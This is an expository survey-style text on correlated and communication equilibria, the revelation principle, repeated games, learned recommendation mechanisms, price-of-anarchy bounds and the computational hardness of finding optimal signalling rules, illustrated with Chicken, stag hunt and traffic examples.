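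If players have private information, the designer has to ask for it first. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, outlines the proof for this case, which he published in 1982. The proof starts with any institution where people send reports, perhaps false ones, and then act, perhaps against instructions. A new designer asks each person for the truth in confidence and computes the reports they would have sent. The designer then runs the old institution on those reports, computes what each person would have done next, and recommends that action. Anyone who could gain by lying to this designer could also have gained by reporting differently in the old institution, which contradicts the assumption that people's behavior there was in equilibrium.

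Françoise Forges extended the argument to games with many stages in 1986. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, explain her proof in terms of "personal mediators". Each player has an assistant who talks to the designer and then advises the player. Players have no reason to mislead or ignore assistants they control. Merging all the assistants with the designer makes each assistant follow its equilibrium instructions automatically. Players can then no longer reprogram their assistants, so they have fewer ways to deviate, and honesty and obedience are still best.

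The principle is a tool for calculation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) notes that such direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions. A researcher finds the best one and then translates it into something more realistic, such as a traffic light. The principle also does not explain how players come to trust the recommendations. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that for learners, limiting signals to one per action can even be harmful. The receiver can then only follow the sender's instructions or ignore them, and it will naturally ignore them early in training, when the sender's signals are mostly random. Lin, Li and colleagues therefore allow more signals than actions.

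### Who holds the private information

In a correlated equilibrium nobody has private information about the payoffs, and obedience is the only requirement. In a *communication equilibrium*, each player has a private type $t_i$, such as being in a hurry, and reports it to the designer. The designer then recommends $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid t)$. Let $\mu(t_{-i}\mid t_i)$ be what player $i$ believes about the other players' types. A player can deviate by reporting some type $r_i$ and then following a plan $d$, which gives the action to take after each recommendation. The rule is valid if

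$$\sum_{t_{-i}}\mu(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_a\left[\pi(a\mid t_i,t_{-i})\,u_i(a,t)-\pi(a\mid r_i,t_{-i})\,u_i(d(a_i),a_{-i},t)\right]\ge 0$$

for every player, true type, report and plan.

The designer must check lying and disobedience together as well as separately. Suppose that in Chicken the row driver is in a hurry half the time, and only that driver knows when. In a hurry, the row driver has the usual payoffs. Otherwise, Daring against a driver who Yields is worth only 5 to the row driver instead of 7. The designer asks the row driver whether they are in a hurry. If the answer is no, the designer tells both drivers to Yield. If the answer is yes, then with probability 0.9 the designer tells the row driver to Dare and the column driver to Yield, and with probability 0.1 the designer tells them the reverse.

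A hurried row driver who is honest and obedient expects 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5. Telling the truth and then disobeying gives less. Claiming not to be in a hurry and then obeying gives 6, but making the same claim and then Daring gives 7, because the designer has told the other driver to Yield. The rule therefore fails, even though neither lying nor disobeying alone would benefit the driver.

The same rule would work if the designer could see who was in a hurry. It would then be a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, the concept that Bergemann and Morris introduced in 2016. The designer now knows the players' types as well as the hidden state $\theta$. If $\mu(\theta,t)$ is the probability of each state and combination of types, the obedience constraints become

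$$\sum_{\theta,\,t_{-i}}\mu(\theta,t)\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi(a\mid\theta,t)\left[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\theta,t)-u_i(b_i,a_{-i},\theta,t)\right]\ge 0$$

for every $i$, $t_i$, $a_i$ and $b_i$. There are no truth-telling constraints because the designer has nothing to ask. As Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design*, describe it, the concept covers every equilibrium outcome that some way of informing the players could produce. Every communication equilibrium also satisfies these constraints, so a designer who has to ask for information can never do better than one who already has it.

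Myerson gives an example of how relying on private reports can reduce the gains from trade. An object is worth \$0 or \$80 to its seller and \$100 or \$20 to a buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose the designer recommends a price halfway between the reported values whenever the buyer's is higher. An honest seller with a value of \$0 expects a profit of \$30, but can expect \$45 by claiming \$80. To keep both sides honest, the designer must sometimes recommend against a sale that would benefit both. In the best rule that treats the two sides alike, a seller at \$0 and a buyer at \$100 trade at \$50. If only one of them has one of these values, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the other with no profit. The total expected gain is about \$33.33, compared with \$35 if they traded whenever it was worthwhile.

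Honesty in this example also depends on keeping the reports secret. A seller with a value of \$0 who found out that the buyer had reported \$100 could claim \$80 and expect 5/6 × 80 = \$66.67 instead of \$50. But the players don't always need a trusted person to collect their reports. Forges (1990), in *Universal Mechanisms*, proved that with four or more players, plain conversation can replace that person if the players also have correlated random signals.

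### Obedience after every history

In a game with several stages, a designer can make later recommendations depend on earlier behaviour. Suppose two players play this game twice.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both playing High would give the highest welfare, 8, but a player told to play High would switch to Middle. The best valid recommendation is for both to play Middle, with welfare 6. Repeating this over two rounds gives 12, but the designer can reach 14 by recommending High to both in the first round, then Middle if both obeyed and Low if anyone did not. Both obey because obeying gives each player 4 + 3 = 7, while switching to Middle in the first round gives 5 + 1 = 6.

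The threat works because Low is a best reply to Low, so the players would carry it out. Suppose the designer instead threatened to recommend High to one player and Low to the other, which would give both of them nothing. After a disobedient first round, the player told to play Low could get 5 from Middle and would not obey. An ordinary equilibrium test does not rule out this threat, because the designer never makes the threatened recommendation if everyone obeys at first. *Sequential rationality* therefore requires obedience to be best after every possible history. This is especially important for learners, whose experiments and mistakes lead to histories that equilibrium play would avoid.

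Sun and Nayyar (2026), in *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents*, give a method for computing such recommendations. Two agents and a designer all see the current state $x$ and the whole history, and the agents' actions affect the next state $x'$. The method starts at the last stage, where it solves a linear program for each state. It then works backwards. If $W_i(x')$ is what agent $i$ expects to earn from the next stage onwards, the obedience constraints at the current stage are

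$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi(a\mid x)\Big[u_i(a,x)+\mathbb{E}[W_i(x')\mid x,a]-u_i(b_i,a_{-i},x)-\mathbb{E}[W_i(x')\mid x,b_i,a_{-i}]\Big]\ge 0.$$

Since the method has already computed every $W_i$, the constraints are linear in the current probabilities.

Sun and Nayyar also state that no other sequentially rational rule does better for the designer, even if it uses the whole history. The High–Middle–Low game is a counterexample. Their method recommends Middle to both players in the second round whatever happened in the first, so disobeying in the first round goes unpunished, and the first recommendation must also be Middle. Total welfare is then 12 instead of 14. The proof wrongly assumes that the designer always continues with the best available recommendations, which leaves out threats to continue with worse ones. The method does describe a designer who chooses anew at every stage and cannot make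 such threats.

Sun and Nayyar tested the method on two agents who send data packets over a shared channel for ten rounds. The designer wanted to use the channel fully and share it fairly. The designer's expected reward was 43.33 with recommendations. With direct control of the agents, it was 43.55 if each agent had to earn at least as much in total as under the recommendations, and 44.83 without that condition. The need for obedience therefore reduced the designer's reward only slightly, and the loss might have been even smaller if the recommendations had used the history. Some of the recommendations look odd, such as one made when the channel could carry only one packet and each agent had two waiting. The designer told both to send one, although the packets would collide. Telling both to wait would have failed because each could then have gained by sending.

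#### Where the revelation principle needs care

The revelation principle still holds for ordinary Nash equilibrium in games with many stages. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that it can fail for *sequential equilibrium*, in which players must also act sensibly after unexpected events and hold beliefs that small mistakes could explain.

In their example, the first player chooses A, B or C and then privately sees a fair coin toss. The designer chooses A or B, and the first player gains 1 if the two choices differ. The first player loses 3 by choosing C, so C is never worth choosing. A second player learns only whether the choices differed, and can then punish the first player by taking 1 away. The second player also loses 1 by punishing, unless the first player chose C and the coin landed heads. The designer wants to recommend A or B at random and then make the same choice, with no punishment. The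 first player will follow the recommendation only if a mismatch would lead to punishment, and the second player will punish only if sure that the first player chose C and saw heads.

Recommendations alone cannot produce that belief. The designer cannot recommend C, because the first player would not obey. A first player who chose C by mistake would report whatever made punishment least likely, so the second player could never be more than 50% sure of heads. The designer can solve this with an extra message, a "free pass", which promises the first player that the designer will almost certainly ignore any later reports. A player with a free pass has no reason to lie. If the designer recommends punishment, the second player can then infer that the first player had a free pass, chose C by mistake and truthfully reported heads. The designer never sends the free pass in equilibrium, but the second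 player's belief depends on the possibility of sending it.

Despite this complication, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that a designer can find every achievable outcome by considering only reports and recommendations, after removing actions that no reasonable belief could justify. However, producing an outcome may require richer messages. The original principle holds unchanged if there is just one player, or if only the players' information or only their actions are hidden. *Information design in multistage games* (Makris and Renou, 2023) extends Bayes correlated equilibrium to games with many stages.

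Zhang and Zhu study players who receive signals from several sources every round and choose which one to use. They prove that the designer can consider only rules under which every player chooses the designer's signal. Obedience then requires players both to prefer the designer's signal to the others and to want to act on it as intended.

### Repeated play and hidden disobedience

Repetition can make a rule valid that would fail in a single round. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, tossing a coin to decide who defects would give each player 3 on average, but the player told to cooperate gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting too. Suppose now that the game goes on indefinitely, each player values a payoff in the next round at $\delta$ times the same payoff now, and any disobedience makes the designer recommend that both defect from then on, for 1 each. A player told to cooperate obeys if

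$$0+\frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 1+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta\ge 1/3$. Even fairly impatient players will therefore obey, and welfare rises from 2 to 6 per round.

This calculation assumes that players look ahead, but many learners do not. Regret is calculated with the other players' actions held fixed, so it leaves out the threat of later punishment. A learner who drives per-signal regret to zero will therefore eventually stop following recommendations to cooperate.

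A threat also works only if someone notices the disobedience. If players' actions are hidden, a designer can use secret random recommendations to find out who disobeyed. Suppose two workers share a project that succeeds with probability 0.9 in a round if both work, 0.6 if one works and 0.3 if neither does. The designer sees only whether the project succeeds. If the designer always tells both to work and the success rate is 0.6, one of them is probably shirking, but the designer cannot tell which.

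Now suppose the designer secretly tells Ann to rest in a random tenth of the rounds and Bob to rest in another tenth. If Ann shirks, the success rate when Bob rests falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while the rate when Ann rests stays at 0.6. If Bob shirks, the pattern reverses. After 1,000 rounds the designer has tested each worker about 100 times, and the difference between 60 successes and 30 is far too large to be luck. The tests have to be secret because if Ann knew when Bob was resting, she could work only in those rounds. David Rahman used this kind of secret monitoring in 2014 to explain how firms could keep to a collusive agreement.

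In a long repeated game, a designer therefore has to worry mainly about undetectable disobedience. *Correlated equilibria of two person repeated games with random signals* (Hillas and Liu, 2016) gives a precise condition for two players who see only noisy signs of each other's actions and care about their long-run average payoff. The payoffs from a distribution of play are achievable if each player gets at least as much as that player could guarantee alone, and if neither gains by switching to an action that looks the same to the other player and reveals at least as much about what the other is doing.

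### Learning a recommendation mechanism

The methods so far need a full description of the game, which may be impossible to write down for a system like city traffic. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) instead trains a neural network on a simulator. In a Bayesian stochastic game, the players have private types and their actions change a shared state over time. The players report their types once, as drivers might enter their destinations in a route-planning app. The network then gives each player a policy, which specifies an action for every state, and makes no further recommendations.

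The policies are public, so the mechanism does not rely on secrecy. They are also stationary, meaning they depend on the current state and not on past play, and deterministic, meaning they involve no randomness. These restrictions make the mechanism easier to run but can lower welfare. In Aumann's version of Chicken, a public and deterministic rule can only pick one of the pure equilibria, with welfare 9, whereas private random recommendations reach 10.5.

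Let $M(\theta)$ be the policies that the network recommends when the players report types $\theta$, and $U_i$ player $i$'s total payoff. The first constraint limits the average gain from lying about one's type and then using the best possible policy $\pi_i'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_{\pi_i',\,\theta_i'}U_i\big(\pi_i',M_{-i}(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-U_i\big(M(\theta),\theta_i\big)\right]\le\varepsilon_1.$$

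The second limits the average gain from not taking part:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_{\pi_i'}U_i\big(\pi_i',M^{\text{out}}_{-i}(\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)-U_i\big(M(\theta),\theta_i\big)\right]\le\varepsilon_2,$$

where $M^{\text{out}}_{-i}$ gives the policies recommended to the others if player $i$ stays out. In training, Guresti and colleagues turn both constraints into penalties, so the network can trade some incentive to deviate for more welfare. Because the constraints are averages, a player with a rare type may still have a lot to gain by lying.

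Training produces policies that punish anyone who stays out, but the other players may not want to carry out the punishment, so the mechanism does not guarantee that players will obey after every history of play. Guresti and colleagues argue that this matters less when the policies are software that players cannot easily change during the game.

Guresti and colleagues tested the mechanism in repeated Chicken and Stag Hunt, a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers, and two traffic games with 10 drivers each. In each game, they combined it with three standard learning algorithms and compared it with the same algorithms trained only to maximize welfare, using five runs. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, the mechanism usually gave somewhat lower welfare, but in Chicken the ordinary algorithms left players with several times as much to gain by lying. In the lane-changing game, it usually reached higher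 welfare and learned faster, except with one of the three algorithms. In the traffic games, welfare results were mixed, but the mechanism left smaller incentives to lie or stay out in every comparison. Guresti and colleagues suspect the welfare gains came from better exploration, because the mechanism also learned from simulated deviations that ordinary training would rarely try.

In this version of Chicken, no mechanism of this kind could completely remove the incentive to deviate. Risk-averse drivers have ordinary Chicken payoffs, while risk-taking drivers always do better by Daring. When the two types meet, the mechanism must tell the risk-averse driver to Yield. A risk-averse driver who meets another risk-averse driver can therefore claim to be risk-taking, Dare, and get 3. To prevent this, the mechanism would have to give each driver in a risk-averse pair 3, but such a pair can earn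 at most 4 in total.

### If the designer can change the rule

All of these results assume *commitment*, meaning that the designer announces a signalling rule and then follows it. Lin and colleagues explicitly require the sender to commit honestly to a rule before the interaction begins. Other models give the designer no reason to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky's mediator does not care about the outcome, so it can commit to any strategy. *Repeated Games With Intervention* (Xiao, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) uses a programmed device with no goals. The device monitors the users of a communication network and can lower their payoffs if they misbehave, which enlarges the set of achievable payoffs and makes cooperation possible among less patient users.

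A designer who does care about the outcome may be tempted to change the rule. In the High–Middle–Low game, suppose the designer promises to recommend Low to both players if someone disobeys in the first round. Once someone has disobeyed, recommending Middle instead would raise welfare from 2 to 6. If the players expect this leniency, they disobey, because disobeying gives a player 5 + 3 = 8 instead of 7. The designer can then do no better than recommend Middle twice, so total welfare is 12 instead of 14.

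A selfish designer can exploit trust that learners have built up from experience. Suppose stags are in the forest half the time and hunters follow a Stag announcement as long as stags were present after at least 60% of past Stag announcements. The designer sells permits to hunt stags. After 100 truthful Stag announcements, the designer starts announcing Stag every round. After $k$ more rounds, the hunters' estimate is about

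$$\frac{100+0.5k}{100+k},$$

which does not fall below 0.6 until $k$ passes 400. For about 400 rounds, welfare averages 1.0 per round, compared with 1.6 under truthful announcements and 1.2 if the hunters had never listened. Learners who gave more weight to recent rounds would notice sooner, but they would also react more to bad luck under an honest rule.

Private signals make cheating by the designer harder to detect, because no player sees the whole draw. *Mechanism Design with Private Communication*, a 2006 paper, studies a designer who talks to each player separately and could manipulate what they hear. It proves a version of the revelation principle with extra constraints that prevent the designer from gaining by such manipulation.

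A designer may also be able to commit for one round but not for later ones. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) analyzes this case for one player with private information and shows that each round's mechanism has to specify what the designer learns as well as what happens. For example, a driver who admits today to not being in a hurry may have to wait at every crossing from tomorrow on, so a driver who foresees this has a reason to lie. The designer may therefore do better by choosing to learn less.

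## How much welfare can signals add?

Even a designer whom every player trusts can raise welfare only as far as the obedience constraints allow. The *price of anarchy* measures how much there is to gain by comparing the worst Nash equilibrium with the best outcome from any combination of actions. If players earn payoffs, it is the total welfare in the worst equilibrium divided by that in the best outcome, and is at most 1. If players incur costs, such as travel time, it is the same ratio for total costs, and is at least 1. For Chicken, it is 9/12, or 0.75.

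Signals can close only part of this gap. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) defines two ratios for games without negative payoffs. The *mediation value* is the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium divided by that of the best Nash equilibrium. The *enforcement value* is the highest possible welfare divided by that of the best correlated equilibrium, so it measures what a designer loses by having to recommend actions instead of dictating them. In Chicken, the two ratios are 10.5/9⅓ = 1.125 and 12/10.5 ≈ 1.14.

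The mediation value can understate how much signals help learners, because its baseline is the best Nash equilibrium, which learners may not reach without signals. In the stag hunt, the mediation value is 1, but a public signal that got two hare hunters to hunt Stag would raise welfare from 1.2 to 2.

### Small games with large gains

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the mediation value is at most 4/3 in games with two players and two actions each. Some versions of Chicken come close to this limit. In one, two drivers get 99 each if both Yield and 0 each if both Dare. If only one Dares, that driver gets 100 and the other gets 1. The best Nash equilibrium has welfare 101. Drawing one of Aumann's three cards at random gives an expected welfare of (198 + 101 + 101)/3 ≈ 133, which is 1.32 times as much.

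There is no limit to how much welfare signals can add when there is a third player, or when one of two players has a third action. Suppose three drivers choose between a main road, worth 1 to anyone on it, and a shortcut. The shortcut is worth 10,000 to a driver who has it alone, 10 each to two drivers, and nothing if all three take it. In the best Nash equilibrium, one driver always takes the shortcut and each of the others takes it with probability 0.9. Those two are indifferent because the shortcut gives each of them 10 only in the tenth of rounds when the other stays off it, which averages to the same 1 as the main road. Both stay off the shortcut in 1% of rounds, and welfare is about 104.

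A designer can instead send one randomly chosen driver to the shortcut with probability 1/19, and two drivers otherwise. A driver who hears "main road" then thinks there is a 10% chance that only one driver is on the shortcut. Switching would gain 9 in that case and lose 1 otherwise, so the driver is willing to obey. Welfare is about 546, more than five times the Nash level, because two drivers stay off the shortcut at the same time in about 5% of rounds instead of 1%. If two drivers on the shortcut got $k$ each instead of 10, these shares would be $1/(2k-1)$ with signals and $1/k^2$ in the Nash equilibrium. The designer's advantage therefore grows without limit as $k$ rises, provided the prize for a lone driver is large enough.

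The gain depends on how crowding affects payoffs. For two roads whose payoffs fall linearly with the number of users, Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the mediation value is at most about 1.62, however many drivers there are. With two drivers, the value is exactly 1 for any number of roads, provided that payoffs don't rise with the number of users.

A counting argument explains why a third player makes such a difference. With $n$ players and two actions each, there are $2n$ obedience constraints, and a rule at a corner of the valid set gives positive probability to at most $2n+1$ combinations of actions. If all $n$ players randomize in a Nash equilibrium, all $2^n$ combinations occur. With three players, that is eight combinations, but a corner allows at most seven, so the equilibrium can't be a corner. Welfare is highest at a corner and, except in special cases, nowhere else. *Extreme Equilibria*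 (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) extends this argument to any number of actions and proves that in almost every game, for any Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomize, some valid rule gives higher welfare. The better rule may be another Nash equilibrium with less randomizing. If at least $8+\log_2 n$ players randomize (18 in a game with 1,024 players), some valid rule makes everyone better off.

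### When signals add nothing

Signals are useless if only one rule is valid, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Games where no action is always best can also have only one valid rule. A game has a *potential* if there is a single function $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Neyman proved in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) that a game has only one correlated equilibrium if its potential is smooth and strictly concave and each player chooses from a bounded, continuous range.

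For example, suppose two farms each sell between 0 and 6 units of the same crop at a price of $12-q_1-q_2$. Farm $i$ earns $q_i(12-q_1-q_2)$, and the potential is

$$\Phi(q)=12(q_1+q_2)-q_1^2-q_2^2-q_1q_2.$$

It is highest when each farm sells 4, for total earnings of 32. If each sold 3, they would earn 36, but no signals can get them there. To see why, let $q^*$ maximize the potential, and suppose a designer recommends a random combination $q$. A farm could respond by moving a small step from its recommended $q_i$ towards $q_i^*$. Under a valid rule this does not pay on average, and adding up over the farms gives

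$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\Phi(q)\cdot(q^*-q)\big]\le 0.$$

A concave function never rises above its tangents, so $\Phi(q^*)-\Phi(q)\le\nabla\Phi(q)\cdot(q^*-q)$. Taking averages shows that the mean of $\Phi(q)$ is at least $\Phi(q^*)$, which is the maximum. So the designer must always recommend a combination that maximizes the potential, and a strictly concave potential has only one maximizer.

Heavy traffic gives a similar result for a different reason. When there are so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects congestion, an equilibrium is a traffic pattern in which all routes in use take the same time and no other route is faster, called a *Wardrop equilibrium*. In a classic example due to Pigou, one road always takes 1 hour and another takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers who use it. In equilibrium, everyone takes the second road and travels for 1 hour, although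 an even split would lower the average to 0.75 hours.

Suppose a designer picks $x$ at random and privately directs that share of drivers to the second road. The average cost is $\mathbb{E}[(1-x)+x^2]$. A driver who ignores the signals and always takes the second road pays $\mathbb{E}[x]$. Following the signals is worthwhile only if

$$\mathbb{E}[1-x+x^2]\le\mathbb{E}[x],\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \mathbb{E}[(1-x)^2]\le 0,$$

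so $x$ must always be 1, as it was without signals.

Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) prove this in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* for every road network in which costs never fall as traffic grows. These games have a convex potential, which equilibrium traffic minimizes. If a signaling rule sometimes produced traffic that did not minimize the potential, some drivers could do better by committing to one fixed route. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore a mixture of Wardrop equilibria, which all have the same costs. The proof compares obeying the signals only with taking a fixed route, so it also covers coarse correlated equilibria. If drivers' regret vanishes, their average cost therefore approaches the Wardrop cost, whatever uninformative signals they see. With a finite number of drivers, the gain from signals shrinks to zero as each driver's share of traffic does.

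This result no longer holds when costs first fall with crowding. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a bar that is unpleasant when empty or packed. Staying home costs 1, and going costs 2 if nobody else goes and 0 if half the population does. In every Wardrop equilibrium the average cost is 1. A designer can lower it to 2/3 by sending nobody on a third of evenings and a random half of the population on the rest. People told to stay home can't tell whether the bar is empty, so they are only just willing to obey. In a similar game with many players, Rudov and colleagues find that payoffs in every Nash equilibrium shrink to zero, while the best signals yield roughly 0.41 per person and direct control would yield roughly 0.55.

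A unique correlated equilibrium does not always determine what learners will do. Koessler and colleagues cite a game by Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta that has one correlated equilibrium but a more efficient coarse correlated equilibrium. Players who commit to following their recommendations before seeing them could therefore do better than players who may reconsider afterwards. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) characterizes the games in which even the coarse correlated equilibrium is unique. In these games, delegating play to an intermediary who can't punish deviators adds nothing.

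### A ceiling on the gain

The price of anarchy compares the best outcome with Nash equilibria, but learners may do worse than any Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, it is valid to recommend Dare to only the first driver with probability 0.4, to only the second with probability 0.4, and to both with probability 0.2. Welfare is then 7.2, compared with 9 in the worst Nash equilibrium.

For many games, however, the usual proof of a price-of-anarchy bound also covers correlated play. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls a game with costs $C_i$ and total cost $C$ *smooth* if there are numbers $\lambda>0$ and $\mu<1$ such that for all combinations $a$ and $a^*$,

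$$\sum_i C_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\le\lambda\,C(a^*)+\mu\,C(a).$$

The left-hand side adds up the cost each player would face after switching alone from $a$ to their part of $a^*$. Smoothness limits how much other players' behaviour can worsen the result of a good action.

Let $a^*$ be the combination with the lowest total cost, and suppose the players' actions $a$ follow some coarse correlated equilibrium. No player gains by committing to $a_i^*$, so

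$$\mathbb{E}[C(a)]\le\sum_i\mathbb{E}[C_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})]\le\lambda\,C(a^*)+\mu\,\mathbb{E}[C(a)].$$

Rearranging gives an expected cost of at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the lowest possible cost. The proof doesn't require players to randomize independently, and it considers only deviations to a fixed action. The bound therefore holds for Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, and for the average play of learners with vanishing regret.

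In congestion games where each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$ work, so the ratio is at most 5/2. If the total travel time of no-regret drivers in such a game averages 100 hours, no designer could bring it below 40 hours, even by choosing everyone's route. Roughgarden also studies a class of games that includes firms choosing where to build facilities, where each new site adds less value the more sites there already are. He proves that equilibrium play in these games reaches at least half of the highest total value, so a designer can at most double it. These bounds are upper limits, and the actual gain may be zero, as in Pigou's example.

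In *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, Roughgarden (2014) extends smoothness bounds to games where players have independent private types, but notes that no general extension exists for correlated types.

### What a designer's information is worth

If the designer knows a hidden state, signals can inform players as well as coordinate them. A natural benchmark is full disclosure, which means announcing the state truthfully to everyone. In *The Power of Signaling*, Nachbar and Xu (2020) prove that, for games with nonnegative costs, the cost under full disclosure is at most $r$ times the cost under the best rule, where $r$ is the largest price of anarchy among the games that players face once they know the state. An equivalent bound holds for payoffs.

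The proof is short. Let $C^*(\theta)$ be the lowest possible total cost in state $\theta$. No signalling rule can have an expected cost below $\sum_\theta\mu_0(\theta)C^*(\theta)$, because players can't do better than the best outcome in each state. With full disclosure, they play an equilibrium of the known game, which costs at most $r\,C^*(\theta)$. Averaging over the states gives

$$C(\text{full disclosure})\le r\sum_\theta\mu_0(\theta)C^*(\theta)\le r\,C(\text{any rule}).$$

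Nachbar and Xu also show that some games reach the bound. A simple version of one of their examples adds a third road to Pigou's network. One road always costs 1. One of the other two is clear and costs $x$, while the other is blocked and costs at least 2, and each is equally likely to be the clear one. If the designer announces which road is clear, everyone takes it and has a cost of 1. Other public announcements do no better. But the designer can privately tell a random half of the drivers which road is clear and tell the rest nothing. The informed drivers then have a cost of 0.5. The others would expect a cost of at least 1.25 if they guessed, so they take the safe road at a cost of 1. The average cost is 0.75, the lowest possible. The best public announcement costs 4/3 times as much, and this ratio equals the price of anarchy in each state. Private signals can thus help even a very large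 crowd of drivers if the signals carry information about the roads.

No such bound exists when the benchmark is sending no signal. Suppose one of two roads is closed and has cost $M$, while the open one has cost 1. Drivers who have to guess have an average cost of $(M+1)/2$, and drivers who know which road is open have a cost of 1, so information can reduce the average cost by an arbitrarily large factor as $M$ grows.

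### The cost of finding the best rule

With many players, the linear program for the best rule becomes too large to solve directly, even if the game has a short description. A few hundred numbers are enough to describe the costs in a network with 100 drivers and two roads, but there are $2^{100}$ combinations of routes.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, showed how to find some correlated equilibrium quickly in many compactly described games. Their algorithm could fail to find an exact equilibrium, which Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013) fixed in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. But Papadimitriou and Roughgarden also proved that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in congestion games, in games where each player's payoff depends only on neighbours in a network, and in several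 other classes. A fast general method would therefore also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The best rule is hard to find even though it is not complicated. With 100 drivers and two roads, it needs at most 201 combinations.

It can even be hard to improve on the worst equilibrium. In *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, Barman and Ligett (2015) start from a game with, say, ten players, in which it is hard to tell whether any combination of actions has a welfare of 100. They change the payoffs to split the welfare equally among the players, and give each player an extra action, opting out. A player who opts out alone gets 10 and leaves the others with nothing. If several opt out, each of them gets 1 and the rest get nothing.

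Everyone opting out is an equilibrium with welfare 10, and no coarse correlated equilibrium is worse. For welfare above 10, a rule must sometimes recommend one of the original combinations. A player who always opts out gets 10 in those cases and loses nothing in the others. The rule is therefore valid only if some original combination gives each player at least 10, for a total of at least 100. Deciding whether an equilibrium with welfare above 10 exists would thus solve the original problem.

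Barman and Ligett extend the result to approximate equilibria and to games with a potential. The result applies to fast learning rules because they are algorithms. These rules can quickly reach an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, but unless every NP problem has a fast randomized algorithm, no such rule can guarantee welfare above that of the worst equilibrium in every one of these games.

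The best rule can still be found quickly in some classes of games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give fast methods for anonymous games, where payoffs depend on how many players choose each action and not on who they are, and for games on networks that are close to trees. Jiang and Leyton-Brown give a more general condition in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011). Their method looks for the combination of actions that maximizes welfare plus a weighted sum of what players would lose by deviating. If a fast algorithm can do this for every choice of weights, the best rule can also be found quickly.

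Barman and Ligett show that an approximate solution to this problem is enough to find a nearly optimal rule. They find such a solution for games in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as total output in a market. In those games, the designer can quickly find a rule whose welfare is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best, if the obedience constraints may be violated by up to $\varepsilon$.

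## Will learners follow signals that carry no reward?

A designer who has found the best signalling rule still cannot be sure that learners will use it. Suppose the players settle on a pure Nash equilibrium $a^*$ and play it in every round, whatever signals they see. Take any player $i$ and any signal $s$. Over the rounds in which the player saw $s$, the total gain from switching to another action $k$ would have been

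$$\sum_{t:\,s_i^t=s}\left[u_i(k,a^*_{-i})-u_i(a^*)\right]\le 0.$$

No term in this sum can be positive, because $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium. The player therefore has no per-signal regret and no swap regret. The argument holds however the designer drew the signals, so it also covers private signals and rules that react to past play. Players who ignore the signals and randomize as in a mixed Nash equilibrium also have vanishing regret.

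If a game has several Nash equilibria, signals that carry no information about payoffs and do not change them cannot guarantee that all no-regret learners will reach a particular one. A designer can guarantee at most the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium, which is 1.2 in the stag hunt and 9 in Chicken. Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the designer can also pay the players up to a fixed total. Learners can still spend all but finitely many rounds in the worse equilibrium while their total regret after $T$ rounds stays below $2\sqrt{T}$.

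In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), agents almost always obey signals once the designer pays them well to do so. Recent work such as *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) still relies on payments, though the average payment approaches zero over time.

Learning separately for each signal does not solve the problem. Suppose each hunter in the stag hunt runs a separate copy of the same learning rule for each public signal. Every copy faces the same game, because the signals do not affect payoffs. If all the copies start with the same expectations, and those expectations lead to Hare, the hunters end up choosing Hare after every signal. The signals can help only if the hunters start with different expectations for different signals.

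### How a margin keeps learners obedient

Some learners may still follow signals, even though no rule can guarantee it. A strategy here assigns an action to each signal. If every obedience margin is positive, obeying is a *strict* equilibrium, meaning that a player who changes the action for any signal that occurs gets a lower expected payoff while the others obey. Occasional mistakes by the others change expected payoffs only slightly, so obeying remains the best reply. Learners who start close enough to obedience and shift towards better actions will therefore get closer to it.

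But ignoring the signals can be a strict equilibrium too, and it attracts nearby learners in the same way. If a designer announces Stag in every round of the stag hunt, obeying is a best response only if the other hunter obeys at least 60% of the time. Hunters who start below that level go back to Hare.

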